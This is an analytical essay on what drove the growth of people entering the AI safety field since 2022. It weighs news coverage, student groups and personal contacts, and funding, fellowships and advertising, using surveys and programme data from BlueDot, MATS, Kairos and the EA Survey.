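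PauseAI's leaders don't think that publicity alone builds a movement. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026), da Rui and Fournes argued that broad exposure can get people to do something easy, but that people mostly take on demanding commitments when someone they trust has already done so. Elsewhere Fournes calls collecting signatures or newsletter subscribers shallower work than PauseAI's, though he says he doesn't mean this as an insult. Both were asking for money to fund organising, so they had a reason to play down broadcasting. But if a popular podcast had brought in many recruits, they would also have had a reason to say so.

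Better figures would be easy to collect. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* suggests that 80,000 Hours could publish how much its traffic rose after Miles made a video of career advice, and that ControlAI could do the same for each of its collaborations. PauseAI already has a team that contacts each new member of its online chat server and matches them with a task, according to its *Growth strategy*. That team could also ask new members what they watched or read before joining.

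### Twenty-seven calls from LinkedIn

On 22 May 2026, Jen, a former Google employee, posted a "Plea to the Laid-off" on LinkedIn, inviting people who had lost tech jobs to consider AI safety. Within 24 hours, 27 people had booked calls. BlueDot then gave Jen a small grant to run the post as an advertisement for 12 days. By 2 June, LinkedIn had displayed it 118,000 times, and 2,200 people had opened the guide that came with it, according to *Learnings from a 'viral' Linkedin post* (2026).

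In the 11 or so calls held by early June, many people needed an introduction to AI safety. Jen had expected callers who had read a book such as "Superintelligence", were convinced, and wanted to know which programme to apply to. Several had worked in trust and safety, the departments that deal with abuse and harmful content on online platforms, and thought AI safety was the same kind of work. One caller was a father who had read about a teenager's suicide and wanted to know how companies could catch such harms earlier.

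The older route had missed these people, which is what the media explanation predicts. Many of them were worried about AI, but not about losing control of it. Jen found it hard to persuade people to share that concern if they lacked the effective altruist habit of weighing distant and uncertain outcomes, though parenthood or reading about AI safety sometimes persuaded them.

By July, Jen could credit the post with about five applications to BlueDot courses, and BlueDot found the same number on its forms. One mid-career caller had got a place on a security residency in Las Vegas, and another had reached the late stages of interviews for an operations job. The number of applications elsewhere is unknown because Jen hadn't used trackable links.

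Even these few didn't come from social media alone. Jen organises effective altruism activities in San Francisco, and others in that community had helped spread the post. Callers also struggled to use what was already online. The guide Jen opened on a call with a software engineer was clearly too much for someone new to the field, and the 80,000 Hours job board was little better for a senior product manager. Jen ended up drawing a simpler map to talk through with people. A caller in London who had already applied for jobs in the field got a list of next steps, starting with coaching from the national effective altruism group and then meeting people nearby who worked on AI safety.

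## The view that personal contacts, student groups and courses still bring people in

Many of Jen's callers were already worried about AI but needed someone to show them where they might fit in. Some people in the field think most newcomers still enter it this way. News or a video can get someone interested, but it usually takes a friend, a student group, a course or a workshop to turn that interest into a career.

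The capacity-building team at Coefficient Giving has argued for this view most fully, in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* by Asya Bergal, the grantmaker who collected the stories of Kidd, Hobbhahn and Brewer. In her team's experience, fairly simple programmes reliably influence people's choice of career, though one might expect those choices to be too haphazard for anyone to influence much. She speculates that people often follow AI safety online in a detached way, and only start to take a change of career seriously when they meet others at the same stage, especially in person.

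Bergal lists "AI 2027" and the AI in Context videos among influential recent work, and her team wants more material that reaches new audiences. But she thinks a few books and videos account for most of the media's effect, whereas a workshop can do a lot of good without being exceptional. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* similarly argues that better language models explain some of the field's growth, but that it would have grown far less without organised recruiting and training. Bergal and 80,000 Hours both have an interest in making this case, since her team funds such programmes, 80,000 Hours is one of them, and both were trying to persuade readers to run more.

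### The surveys of 2020 and 2023

Bergal's main evidence is the 2023 survey, in which Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked people, without prompting, for their top four influences. The 329 respondents worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They included staff at AI companies and policy organisations, as well as promising people early in their careers. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding.

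| Influence named without prompting, 2023 | People | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| University group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA conferences (EA Global and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| "Broad group" (probably city and national groups) | 22 | 7% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Lightcone, which runs LessWrong | 15 | 5% |
| – LessWrong itself | 12 | 4% |
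| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| EA Forum | 11 | 3% |
| Redwood Research (mostly its bootcamps) | 9 | 3% |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 9 | 3% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |

Ten more influences had five to seven mentions each. Few people named courses or research fellowships. Six named MATS, five named the online AI Safety Fundamentals course and seven named Redwood's bootcamps, though all of these were new at the time. Some of the credit given to university groups may belong to the AI Safety Fundamentals course, because at least nine of the groups ran it as a reading group in early 2022.

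Writing was mentioned more often than the top of the table suggests. The table's six authors and the blog Cold Takes received 106 mentions in total, compared with 104 for university and "broad" groups. The comparison is rough because someone who named both Singer and Ord counts twice in the first total. 80,000 Hours is also hard to classify, since some people know it through its website and others through an hour-long conversation with an adviser.

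The 2020 survey has better evidence on personal contacts. Its 217 respondents also named about four factors each, but Open Philanthropy published the results mainly as shares of all 867 answers, so most of the percentages can't be compared with those from 2023. Only 38% of the answers named a particular person, organisation, piece of writing or group. Organisations received roughly 40% of those mentions, individuals 30%, writing 15%, and groups and forums 10%. The other 62% of answers ranged from "EA community" to a supportive family.

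The 2023 table has no row for individuals, possibly because each name came up too rarely to make a list of common answers. Open Philanthropy reported that in 2020, no one person had introduced more than two of the respondents to effective altruism or related ideas. A table of common answers could easily miss friends and mentors even if they mattered to nearly everyone.

Open Philanthropy's 2020 and 2023 surveys produced similar rankings, with groups and 80,000 Hours leading the unprompted answers in both. In 2020, the Centre for Effective Altruism, credited mostly for its conferences, came third by one measure, although fewer than 8% of respondents named it. The 12% for conferences in 2023 doesn't show that they became more important, because Open Philanthropy found its respondents differently that year.

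In 2020 the ranking depended heavily on how Open Philanthropy asked the question. When it showed people a list of 34 influences, groups fell to fourth or seventh place. Open Philanthropy itself rose from 13th or 15th to first or second, but it had sent out the survey, and the answers weren't anonymous. Its staff trusted the prompted answers less, and the 2023 table uses unprompted ones. But Bergal admits that respondents may still have had Open Philanthropy's grantees in mind, because they knew who was asking.

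### Who answered, and when they had started

Open Philanthropy ran both surveys partly to evaluate its own grants. It says that some of the advisers who helped choose the 242 people invited in 2020 worked at organisations the survey asked about. It also notes that a fair number of the 2020 respondents had founded or run the groups they credited. Running a group may well change someone's career, but it is different from being recruited by one as a stranger. In 2023 Open Philanthropy found some respondents through the programmes it was evaluating, and people found through a programme are more likely to name it.

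The 60% figure also partly reflects how much of the field the team funds. It has funded MATS, BlueDot, 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and many student groups, so most people who spent a long time in the field would have come across something it supported.

Timing is a bigger problem. Rose thinks most of the influences in the 2020 survey date from 2015 to 2018, and even those in the 2023 survey mostly predate ChatGPT. In 2020, the funder's advisers typically noticed people two to four years after those people first heard of these ideas. At that rate, someone who first read about AI risk in spring 2023 would have been noticed between 2025 and 2027. The 2023 survey therefore came too early to include many of the people the media might have brought in after ChatGPT, so it can't show that the media mattered less than groups in that period.

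Bergal warns readers not to treat the figures as current. In July 2026, however, Chin and Rodskog cited the 2023 survey in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* as evidence that university groups are one of the most common routes into the field.

### How an introduction becomes a job

The nine career histories that Bergal published show how personal contacts can help someone who is already interested. Max Nadeau decided in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that someone should make sure it went well, but he didn't know anyone was working on this until he met people at Harvard who were. One of them put him in touch with the organisers of a small workshop series in the San Francisco Bay Area, which he attended in 2022. Another guest, Tao Lin, offered him a job teaching at a bootcamp run by Redwood Research, an AI safety lab,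 with three weeks to learn the material. Nadeau stayed in the Bay Area for six weeks instead of the three days he had planned. The teaching led to an internship, through which he met the person who later offered him a job. He now makes grants for technical research at Coefficient Giving.

Adam Kaufman had also thought from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening, but he assumed it wouldn't come in his lifetime. He joined the Harvard AI safety group's reading course, made most of his close friends there, and became more worried as language models improved. At a retreat he talked to Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, and he thinks that conversation probably got him his current job. He did MATS at Redwood, then took time off from university and stayed on at Redwood.

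Neel Nanda read Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality at 14 and found LessWrong and effective altruism through it. He joined the EA group at Cambridge but still expected to go into finance. In his second year, an adviser at 80,000 Hours told him he was too much of a perfectionist about AI safety careers and put him in touch with people who worked in the field. He already knew some of them but hadn't thought to ask them about it. After graduating in 2020, he nearly took a job at the trading firm Jane Street. Instead he did three AI safety internships in a row, one of which he calls "kind of useless" in terms of impact, and then joined Anthropic. He is now at Google DeepMind.

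Nadeau and Kaufman both knew about the idea of AI safety years before they met anyone who worked on it, and Nanda had read about it long before he considered it as a job. Other people then told them that the jobs existed, invited them to events and encouraged them to apply. Gabriel Wu, who later ran the Harvard group and now works at OpenAI, remembers older students making sure he applied for opportunities. Hobbhahn also received a personal grant, which removed his worry that AI safety work was financially irresponsible.

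The nine histories fit the view well, but six have dates showing that the person started in 2022 or earlier, and the other three (Kaufman, Wu and Brewer) have no dates. Nobody mentions ChatGPT or a news story. Bergal looked for people who had started fairly recently but had already done visibly useful work, which would exclude most people who arrived in 2024. Three of the nine came through Harvard and then Redwood, so the list draws heavily on a few places.

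### What would have happened anyway

People can call something a decisive influence even if it only made them start sooner. Brewer named her friends at Oxford as one of her most important influences, but guessed that without them she would have taken AI safety seriously perhaps six months later. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, credits a grant and the GovAI fellowship with starting his career, but says he would probably have entered the field anyway.

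One comparison from the 2020 survey counts against the claim that groups matter so much. About 7% of respondents had been undergraduates at MIT and about 8% at each of Oxford and Cambridge, which are nearly three times as big. Relative to its size, MIT supplied about twice as many respondents, according to Open Philanthropy. Yet most of the credit given to groups at leading universities went to those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard, and Rose names MIT as a place where a group might have done much more. MIT's 7% is only about 15 people, and a technical university may attract more students interested in AI. Still, people evidently went from MIT into this kind of work without a strong group there.

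The figures for courses need similar caution. 80,000 Hours reports that BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people and that nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. McAleese's estimate for the entire field was about 1,100. Even if the true number were twice that, people who had taken a BlueDot course would make up nearly half the field. The two counts probably define the field differently, and some people probably already worked in it when they took a course. 80,000 Hours credits BlueDot with only some of those careers. As an illustration, it supposes the courses made each person about 10% more likely to join, which would account for nearly 100 careers.

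### Student groups since 2022

The number of student groups working on AI safety appears to have nearly doubled during 2022, before ChatGPT's release at the end of November. *AI safety university groups* reported that there were more than 80 university EA groups that year, but only 16 groups known to be doing much on AI safety. A later update put the number of AI safety groups at about 30 by November.

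A later guide, *AI safety university organizing*, probably from 2024, puts the number of student groups at about 70 worldwide. Many had begun inside EA groups and then become independent. About 15 organisers voted on strategy at a workshop that August, and nine disagreed that joint social events with the campus EA club were fine. So students may still come in through a group of friends, as Brewer did, but those friends are less likely to be effective altruists.

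Much of the later growth has come through Kairos, a nonprofit founded in mid-2024 that also runs SPAR. Its Pathfinder programme gives student organisers money and a mentor. According to Kairos, Pathfinder took over the funding of AI safety student groups from Open Philanthropy in July 2025 and has grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100. Some universities have more than one organiser, so the number of universities is smaller.

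Some individual groups now send a fair number of people into the field. Khire, yix and colleagues report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that more than 15 of the group's members got AI safety roles that year. They call the year an outlier and advise other groups to look deliberately for promising people in their introductory courses.

But Chin and Rodskog found an AI safety group at only 37 of the top 100 American universities. They think a group usually forms only when an unusual student decides to start one, and that many other students could but are put off by the work or have never thought of it. With funding from Kairos, they are now looking for students who could start groups at universities including Duke, New York University and Johns Hopkins. Most of the 100 still had no group after more than three years of news about AI, which supports the view that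 interest needs someone to organise it. If their project succeeds, researchers could also learn how much groups matter by comparing universities that gained one with similar universities that didn't.

### People the news had already interested

In 2022 most students hadn't heard of AI safety, even those who were interested in AI. *AI safety university groups* suggested leaving "existential risk" and "artificial general intelligence" out of a group's publicity to make the group seem more mainstream. In the later guide, nearly all the organisers who voted thought advertising should mention catastrophic risk explicitly. These were different people, and they may simply have disagreed with the earlier advice. But by then Hinton and the heads of the leading AI companies had signed the extinction statement, so a student group could warn of the same risk without sounding so eccentric.

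Organisers had also begun to worry less about finding people and more about choosing them. They voted nine to two in favour of being selective about who joined an introductory course, for example by accepting fewer than half of applicants. They also liked application forms that took at least 15 minutes, because these put off students who would probably have dropped out.

Some newcomers arrive with other concerns, as Jen's callers did. An organiser at the University of Buenos Aires described a physics professor who came to learn how to reduce bias in her research and found that AI safety was a much bigger subject than she had expected. At Yale, membership has grown rapidly in both the AI alignment group and a general AI club that runs technical projects, according to Digital Watch's *Yale students explore AI through clubs and fellowships*. If general AI clubs are growing too, the safety groups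 probably owe some of their growth to a wider interest in AI.

Kairos gives the clearest sign that programmes now receive people who are already interested because of the news. SPAR had 6,000 applications for its latest round in 2026, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Many applicants said that recent events had triggered their interest, such as Anthropic's model Claude Mythos or an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kairos doesn't say how many. It thinks that weak applications have increased a lot and strong ones have increased more slowly. SPAR expected to accept well over 500 people, or roughly one for every 12 applications.

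Kairos nevertheless thinks that people who have heard about AI safety often need something more before they change careers. It considers short, in-person workshops the best way it knows to get them into full-time work, and planned six between June and November 2026 for about 30 people each. The total of about 180 places is far smaller than the number of applicants to SPAR.

Newcomers may also be progressing faster. Kairos used to estimate that its most promising participants needed one to three years to start doing useful work, and now estimates five to nine months. It thinks this is mainly because people feel more urgency, and some have left university or well-paid jobs. If this is right, a big news story could affect applications within months, at least among the most committed newcomers.

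Kairos has found about 80 people who took full-time jobs at AI safety organisations after its programmes. It believes it was the main influence on a large share of them, partly because many had not taken part in any other organisation's programmes. But the same would be true of someone who had spent a year watching videos about AI risk before applying to SPAR.

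## The view that money, places and advertising produced the surge

That applicant could apply only because someone had paid for SPAR to grow and had publicised it. Since 2022, more courses and fellowships have become available, some pay much better, and organisers have started to advertise. Each of these changes could raise applications even if the public were no more worried about AI than before.

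Few people argue for this as a complete explanation, though several argue for parts of it. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd calls outreach and growth critical because most smart people are outside the field. He adds that funders could slow its growth, as a last resort, by restricting grants. *On revolutionary love in AI safety* says that a lot of money seems to go into attracting more people to the field, but that many of them then get no money to work on the problem. Neither essay claims that money caused the surge. The idea that better pay and a weaker job market drew people in is an inference, based mostly on these changes happening at about the same time as the surge.

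### How BlueDot learned to advertise

BlueDot is the best case to examine because its staff have written openly about what worked and what didn't. It relied on word of mouth at the start of 2023, then bought LinkedIn advertisements for its March 2024 alignment course. *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) reports that BlueDot accepted 14% of the applicants who came through the ads, the lowest rate for any source. Of those who took part, a third dropped out, about twice the average, and none produced a high-quality project. The sample was small. About 51% of all applications still came through personal recommendations.

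By June, BlueDot Impact was advertising on LinkedIn, Twitter, Reddit and two smaller sites used by tech workers, Blind and DEV. It left out university students, who were cheap to reach but had poor attendance on earlier courses. One of its six LinkedIn audiences was tech professionals interested in AI and open to switching jobs. Early figures suggested that LinkedIn ads were at least ten times as cost-effective as in March. Part of the budget went on ads shown to people who already worked in AI safety, some of whom mentioned seeing them on Twitter and Reddit.

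BlueDot advertised its AI governance course for the first time in August and received more than 1,100 applications. About 15% of the people it accepted had come through paid marketing, according to BlueDot Impact's *Learnings from advertising on LinkedIn, Twitter, Politico*. If that share was typical, advertising explains little of BlueDot's growth. Without the ads, it would have trained roughly 3,000 people in 2024 instead of 3,500, still more than three times as many as in 2023.

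However, advertising can increase the number of applications more than the number of entrants. One LinkedIn ad for the governance course promoted the certificate participants receive. It brought in applicants more cheaply than any other ad, but their acceptance rate was among the lowest. BlueDot still thought a better-targeted version was worth running. An organisation that ran such ads on a large scale could report a surge of applications while admitting much the same people as before.

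Running more courses probably mattered more than advertising them. BlueDot Impact planned to launch a course every month in 2024, four or five times as many as before, and the number of people it trained rose almost fourfold. The similarity between these increases may be partly coincidence, because BlueDot elsewhere says its monthly courses began in 2025. But it also says that a shortage of facilitators, who lead the discussion groups, had usually limited how many people it could admit. It then started paying people to lead five to ten groups each. So at least some of the growth came from admitting people it would previously have had to turn away.

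### When the money came

Most of BlueDot's money arrived after this growth had begun. Open Philanthropy gave it £300,000 (about $389,000) in July 2023. In August 2024 it granted about $5 million over two years, according to its *BlueDot Impact general support (2024)*. By then BlueDot had already advertised and run two alignment courses that year. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy reduced the grant to about $2.5 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)*. It may have done so because a larger grant was about to replace the second year. The new grant was for $25.6 million over three years, according to Good Ventures, the foundation whose money Open Philanthropy mainly distributes.

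BlueDot's own figures are similar. It raised $5 million in 2024 and $25 million in 2025. Its total is now $71 million, so about $41 million must have come in other years, probably mostly 2026. It has awarded $12.6 million in grants and plans to grow from 20 staff to 50 within a year. It also now offers between $20,000 and $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs and move into the field. That offer could easily attract applicants who wouldn't have come for a free online course, but it came too late to explain the growth in 2023 and 2024.

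Asya Bergal says the capacity-building team at Coefficient Giving, BlueDot's main funder, gave away more than $150 million in 2025. The team has 11 staff, a third of the organisation's grantmaking capacity for AI. A commenter on *A plea to the laid-off from an ex-Googler* puts Coefficient Giving's grants for technical safety research that year at $140 million. If that figure is right, Coefficient Giving spent about as much on recruiting and training people as on technical research, although the capacity-building total includes some work on risks other than AI.

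GovAI, which Coefficient Giving also funds, nearly doubled its spending in 2025, to $11.9 million. Its applications nearly doubled too, but it had also added a third fellowship round. If all the applications were for fellowships, the average round received about 4,850 in 2024 and 6,000 in 2025, an increase of only 24%. More than half of the rise would then come from adding a round. The extra round was GovAI's first in Washington, so it probably also attracted Americans who would not have moved to Britain for three months.

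### Fellowships at AI companies

AI companies have started their own fellowships, which pay far more than MATS. Anthropic began with a pilot in March 2025, planned for 10 to 15 people and aimed mainly at mid-career technical professionals who wanted to move into safety research. It has since hosted more than 200 fellows. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot in April 2026 for external researchers, engineers and practitioners. It promised a monthly stipend but didn't say how many people it would take.

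| Fellowship | Length | Pay | Research budget per fellow | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $1,250 a week, plus housing, meals and travel | $12,000 in total | about 120 |
| Anthropic, first round, 2025 | 6 months | $2,100 a week | about $10,000 a month | 10–15 planned |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 4 months | $3,850 a week | about $15,000 a month | over 200 since early 2025 |
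| OpenAI, 2026–27 | nearly 5 months | monthly stipend | computing support | – |

The Anthropic fellowship now pays a little more than $65,000 for four months, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. At the first round's rate, six months came to about $54,600. Not all of the new places are for safety research, however, since the programme now has separate tracks for subjects such as reinforcement learning and machine learning systems.

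Company fellowships can't have caused the earlier growth in applications, because applications to MATS had already jumped by summer 2024, months before Anthropic's first fellows started. MATS's pay can't explain the increase either. Its fellows earned $30 an hour in winter 2023–24, or about $1,200 for a 40-hour week, and for summer 2026 it offered $15,000 for 12 weeks, or $1,250 a week. Pay therefore rose by about 4%, probably less than prices did, while applications rose about fivefold.

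More places can't explain all of that rise either. When a programme adds places, each applicant's chances improve, so more people should apply. But if nothing else had changed, people would have little reason to keep applying once the odds were worse than before. The odds at MATS got much worse, so either more people had become interested, or applying had become easier, or a place had become more valuable because of the jobs it could lead to.

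### A way into a well-paid industry

Over 35% of Anthropic's former fellows went on to work there full-time on AI safety. Anthropic doesn't require fellows to have a doctorate, experience in machine learning or published papers. For a programmer or physicist who wants to work at an AI company, a safety fellowship may therefore be a better route than applying for an ordinary job. *Why the smartest engineers are rewriting their career paths right now*, by the venture capital firm SignalFire, reports more than 250 applicants for each software engineering job at the top AI labs. Jobs there attract about three times as many applicants as the average American job.

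Ordinary software jobs have also become harder to get. SignalFire describes fierce competition at every level, including internships. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter, quotes an engineer and former founder with eight years' experience who couldn't get a phone interview. This could push people towards AI safety, especially those early in their careers with fewer contacts.

But a small company's director of engineering told the same newsletter that the company had stopped taking open applications because too many were AI-generated. If employers everywhere are getting more applications, some of the increase in applications to AI safety programs has causes outside the field. Comparing application growth at MATS with that at ordinary software internships over the same years would roughly show how much.

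No direct evidence shows that pay or layoffs moved large numbers of applicants. The closest evidence is in *New talent is coming to AI safety*, which draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people who run organisations or help them hire. Five of the 25 interviewees said public debate about AI risk was reaching people outside the field just as government, nonprofits and big technology companies were shedding experienced staff. Organisations were getting hundreds of applications for single jobs, and one had received 670 for a post in special projects.

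The professionals themselves, though, cited the risk of catastrophe, a wish to use their experience on something that mattered, and being parents. At least three had left secure, well-paid jobs, which a shortage of work can't easily explain. Most had come forward after the same team's earlier article on hiring in AI safety, so they were probably more committed than the average applicant. They also had an obvious reason not to mention needing the salary, since employers in the field often screen people for their values.

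Jen's LinkedIn post, which followed layoffs at Meta, appealed more directly to people who had lost their jobs. It suggested adding AI safety to an ordinary job search, since a few more applications would take little effort and might lead to a well-paid, important job. Only a handful of known applications followed, and one caller said that money was no longer the most important thing and that they wanted to do something for the common good. A commenter on *Learnings from a ‘viral’ Linkedin post* wrote that jobs in AI safety were "more abundant and lucrative now than ever before", but did not say how many people had applied for that reason.

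### Did the funders just follow the news?

One objection is that programmes and funders expanded partly because ChatGPT had made many people interested in AI. If so, more places and advertising turned that interest into applications, and it makes little sense to treat them as a separate cause. BlueDot's history fits this fairly well, since its biggest grants came after it had shown it could fill its courses.

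In 2023, however, money became scarcer while attention grew. The crypto exchange FTX, whose founders had been major donors to the field, collapsed in November 2022, the same month that ChatGPT came out. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had paid for Hobbhahn's first safety research, raised its standard for grants at the end of 2022 because less money was available. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues explain in *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* that the fund then ran short of cash itself. It raised the standard several more times, until about September 2023.

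MATS was short of money that year too, yet its summer applications and LessWrong's traffic both rose sharply. MATS had also roughly doubled its places, which may explain part of the rise in applications. But extra places can't explain the rise in traffic at LessWrong, where anyone could already open an account. Money therefore probably did little to cause the first wave of interest. Its role in the second half of the year is less clear, because MATS cut its stipend and its applications dipped that winter.

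BlueDot's website gives some evidence on the other side. According to Jones, its traffic from Google had been very stable for about a year before BlueDot improved the site in early 2024. The site then appeared in search results about 16 times as often, and clicks nearly tripled. Jones is reluctant to credit the new site alone, because BlueDot was also running more courses and interest in AI safety was growing. But the stable year included the spring of the pause letter and Hinton's resignation. If that news had sent many people looking for a course, BlueDot's search traffic should have risen then, unless its old site ranked too low for them to find it. This evidence is limited, because search brought in only 8% of applications.

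Funders have also paid for some of the attention. The Long-Term Future Fund was Robert Miles's first significant funder, and its 2023–24 grants included $121,575 for a year of his videos and other outreach. Coefficient Giving funds 80,000 Hours, which made the "AI 2027" video. Application forms can fail to show the role of this spending. *What do applicants mean when they say they come from LinkedIn?* (Jones, 2024) found that at least 32% of BlueDot applicants who simply said they came "from LinkedIn" had come through its standard ads.

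The best test would be a programme that had kept its number of places, pay and advertising the same since 2022. If its first-time applicants had still tripled, its own expansion couldn't be the reason. MATS has kept its pay roughly the same, but not its number of places. Other programmes could still affect who applied to a programme that hadn't changed, because someone might see a BlueDot ad, take the course and then apply there. The jobs it led to would also have become better paid. So its organisers would need to ask applicants which courses they had taken and which jobs they hoped to get.

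Advertising is the easiest part to test. BlueDot could run its ads in randomly chosen cities and compare total applications from those cities with applications from the rest. The difference would include people who saw an ad and later applied through a friend's link, but not people who would have applied anyway. The collapse of FTX allows a similar comparison for money, since it had nothing to do with public interest in AI. If applications grew just as fast at programmes that lost funding as at similar programmes that didn't, money was probably not the main cause.

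Programmes could test the effect of layoffs in a similar way. Many applicants send a CV, so programmes could check whether applications from Meta employees jumped after the cuts of May 2026, and whether they rose more than applications from people at companies that had kept their staff.

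## What entrants say about where they heard and what moved them

Ruth, an invented newcomer, is a software developer in Leeds. In May 2023 she reads in a newspaper that Geoffrey Hinton has left Google to warn people about AI. A year later she hears an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast on the same subject. Early in 2025 she clicks on a LinkedIn advertisement for a BlueDot course and signs up. A friend she makes on the course urges her to apply to MATS, and she gets in. Which of these she credits depends on the question she is asked.

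| Question | Ruth's honest answer | Explanation it seems to support |
|---|---|---|
| Where did you first hear of effective altruism? | 80,000 Hours | unclear |
| How did you hear about this BlueDot course? | LinkedIn | advertising or social media |
| How did you hear about MATS? | A friend | personal contacts |
| What most influenced your career? | The course, her friend, the podcast | mostly contacts and courses |
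| Where did you first come across the idea that advanced AI could be dangerous? | A newspaper | news and video |

Someone who saw only the MATS form would conclude that friends bring people into AI safety, while someone who saw only the BlueDot form would credit LinkedIn. But Ruth would not have met her friend without the advertisement, and she might have scrolled past the advertisement if she hadn't read about Hinton. Almost all the published figures are answers to questions like the first four, but the media explanation depends most on answers to the fifth.

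### Where people first hear of effective altruism

The longest series of figures comes from the EA Survey, which Rethink Priorities now runs. Every edition since 2014 has included a question about where people first heard of effective altruism. LessWrong was the largest source in 2014, when 39.1% of respondents named it, but by 2024 its share was in single digits. Its share fell partly because other sources grew, but the 2018 survey showed that the number of newcomers from LessWrong had also been falling since 2015.

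The share of respondents who named 80,000 Hours rose from between 3% and 5% in 2014 and 2015 to 15.8% in 2024. Among the people who had joined most recently, it was 24.6%. Slightly more respondents overall named personal contacts, at 17.9%, down from about 22% in 2022.

| Source | First heard of EA there, 2024 | Important for getting involved, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal contact | 17.9% | 45% |
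| 80,000 Hours | 15.8% | 59.2% |
| Astral Codex Ten (Scott Alexander's blog) | 8.4% | 25.4% |
| Local or university EA group | about 8% | 30.6% |
| LessWrong | under 10% | about 20% |

Podcasts brought in a larger share of the people who joined effective altruism between 2015 and 2022 than of those who joined later, when interest in AI took off. This decline could count against the media explanation, or it could reflect a change in one show. Half of the 136 people who first heard of effective altruism on a podcast named Sam Harris's "Making Sense", so the figures would look much the same if Harris talked about the movement less after 2022. The survey was also too early to capture any effect of the "AI 2027" video.

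Few people cited news coverage. Of the 65 who said an article had introduced them to the movement, six named a philosophical essay by Peter Singer, three named a New Yorker profile, and three named stories about FTX or its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried.

80,000 Hours scored higher partly because about 18.5% of respondents had found the survey through it, and they were more likely to name it. Excluding them lowers the share who first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours from 15.8% to 11.5%, and the share who called the organization important for getting involved from 59.2% to 53.2%. This probably overcorrects, because people whom 80,000 Hours did introduce to the movement are also more likely to read its emails. If how respondents found the survey were the only source of bias, the true share who first heard of the movement through 80,000 Hours would be between 11.5% and 15.8%.

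The same check matters more for Astral Codex Ten. Its share as a first source seemed to have nearly doubled since 2022, from 4.4% to 8.4%, but excluding respondents who came to the survey from the blog lowers the later figure to 4.6%.

A much bigger problem is that the survey is about effective altruism, which people often join for some other reason before turning to AI. In earlier EA Surveys, about 60% of respondents who prioritized the long-term future had previously prioritized a different cause. 80,000 Hours only made AI its main focus in early 2025, so many of the people it introduced to effective altruism by 2024 may have come to read about global poverty or choosing a career.

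The survey also misses people who come to AI safety directly. A developer who reads a newspaper, takes a BlueDot course and applies to MATS may never think of herself as an effective altruist, and would have little reason to fill in the form. If the media explanation is right, there should be more people like her every year. The EA Survey therefore shows fairly well that LessWrong lost its place as the main way into effective altruism, mostly before ChatGPT, but it provides little information about who has entered AI safety since.

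### From hearing to getting involved

LessWrong's role in getting people involved has declined less than its role in introducing them to effective altruism. In 2014, 44.1% of respondents said it had been important for getting them involved. That share fell to about 20% by 2017 and has stayed there since, though fewer than one in ten respondents first heard of effective altruism there. Newcomers can easily encounter the ideas elsewhere and read the older texts afterwards, as many BlueDot participants presumably do.

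Among respondents highly engaged in effective altruism, 60.9% said personal contact with effective altruists had been important, compared with 26.5% of the rest. For EA groups, the figures were 40.5% and 19%. For 80,000 Hours they were much closer, at 62.1% and 55.8%. This would make sense if a website or podcast can interest almost anyone, but it takes other people to get someone deeply involved.

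We would also expect this if deeply involved people simply meet more effective altruists. The survey's definition of engagement adds to the problem, because it gave attending an EA Global conference as an example of considerable engagement. Among highly engaged respondents, 24.9% credited EA Global, against 3.3% of the others, and much of that gap follows from the definition. The gap for personal contacts has the same problem to a lesser degree, because other examples of high engagement included organising a meetup and helping to lead a group.

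The researchers also read 1,196 written answers to estimate how many people first heard of effective altruism because someone was promoting it. They found active promotion, such as an advertisement, a group or a talk by a well-known effective altruist, in 31.2% of the answers. Another 24% of people had come across something effective altruists had made, for example by searching for ethical careers. The remaining 44.8% had heard in some other way, such as from a friend or a journalist outside the movement.

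These figures put a rough upper limit on advertising's share of effective altruism's growth. All active promotion accounts for less than a third of first contacts, and paid advertising is only part of that. About half the people who found 80,000 Hours, which spent heavily on advertising, did so without any active promotion. But a friend who passes on a link may have seen it in an advertisement, and the researchers would have counted that as no outreach.

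### What LessWrong's users say

LessWrong's moderators saw newcomers arrive from TIME in spring 2023. But in the forum's survey later that year, only five of the roughly 520 people who answered a question about how they found the site named a newspaper or other news source. The largest group, 28.5%, had come through "Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality", followed by 16.3% through Scott Alexander's blog and 11.1% through a friend.

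Even among people who had found the community within the previous five years, the Harry Potter story was the most common source, at 21.5%, while five people (1.7%) named the news. A year later, 42 respondents had been around for a year or less. Nine of them had come from Alexander's blog, eight from the story, and seven from another blog, and only two said a friend had told them about the site.

Most of the people who came from the news may not have stayed, which would reconcile this with what the moderators saw. Some had joined to call the regulars a cult, and others ran into the new limits on posting. By the time of the survey, the forum may have kept the newcomers who resembled its older users and lost the rest. The survey also offered an answer for news that was "positive towards Less Wrong", which hardly describes Yudkowsky's article about AI in TIME. Someone who read the article and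 then searched for his name could reasonably have ticked "search engine", an answer chosen by 7.5% of respondents.

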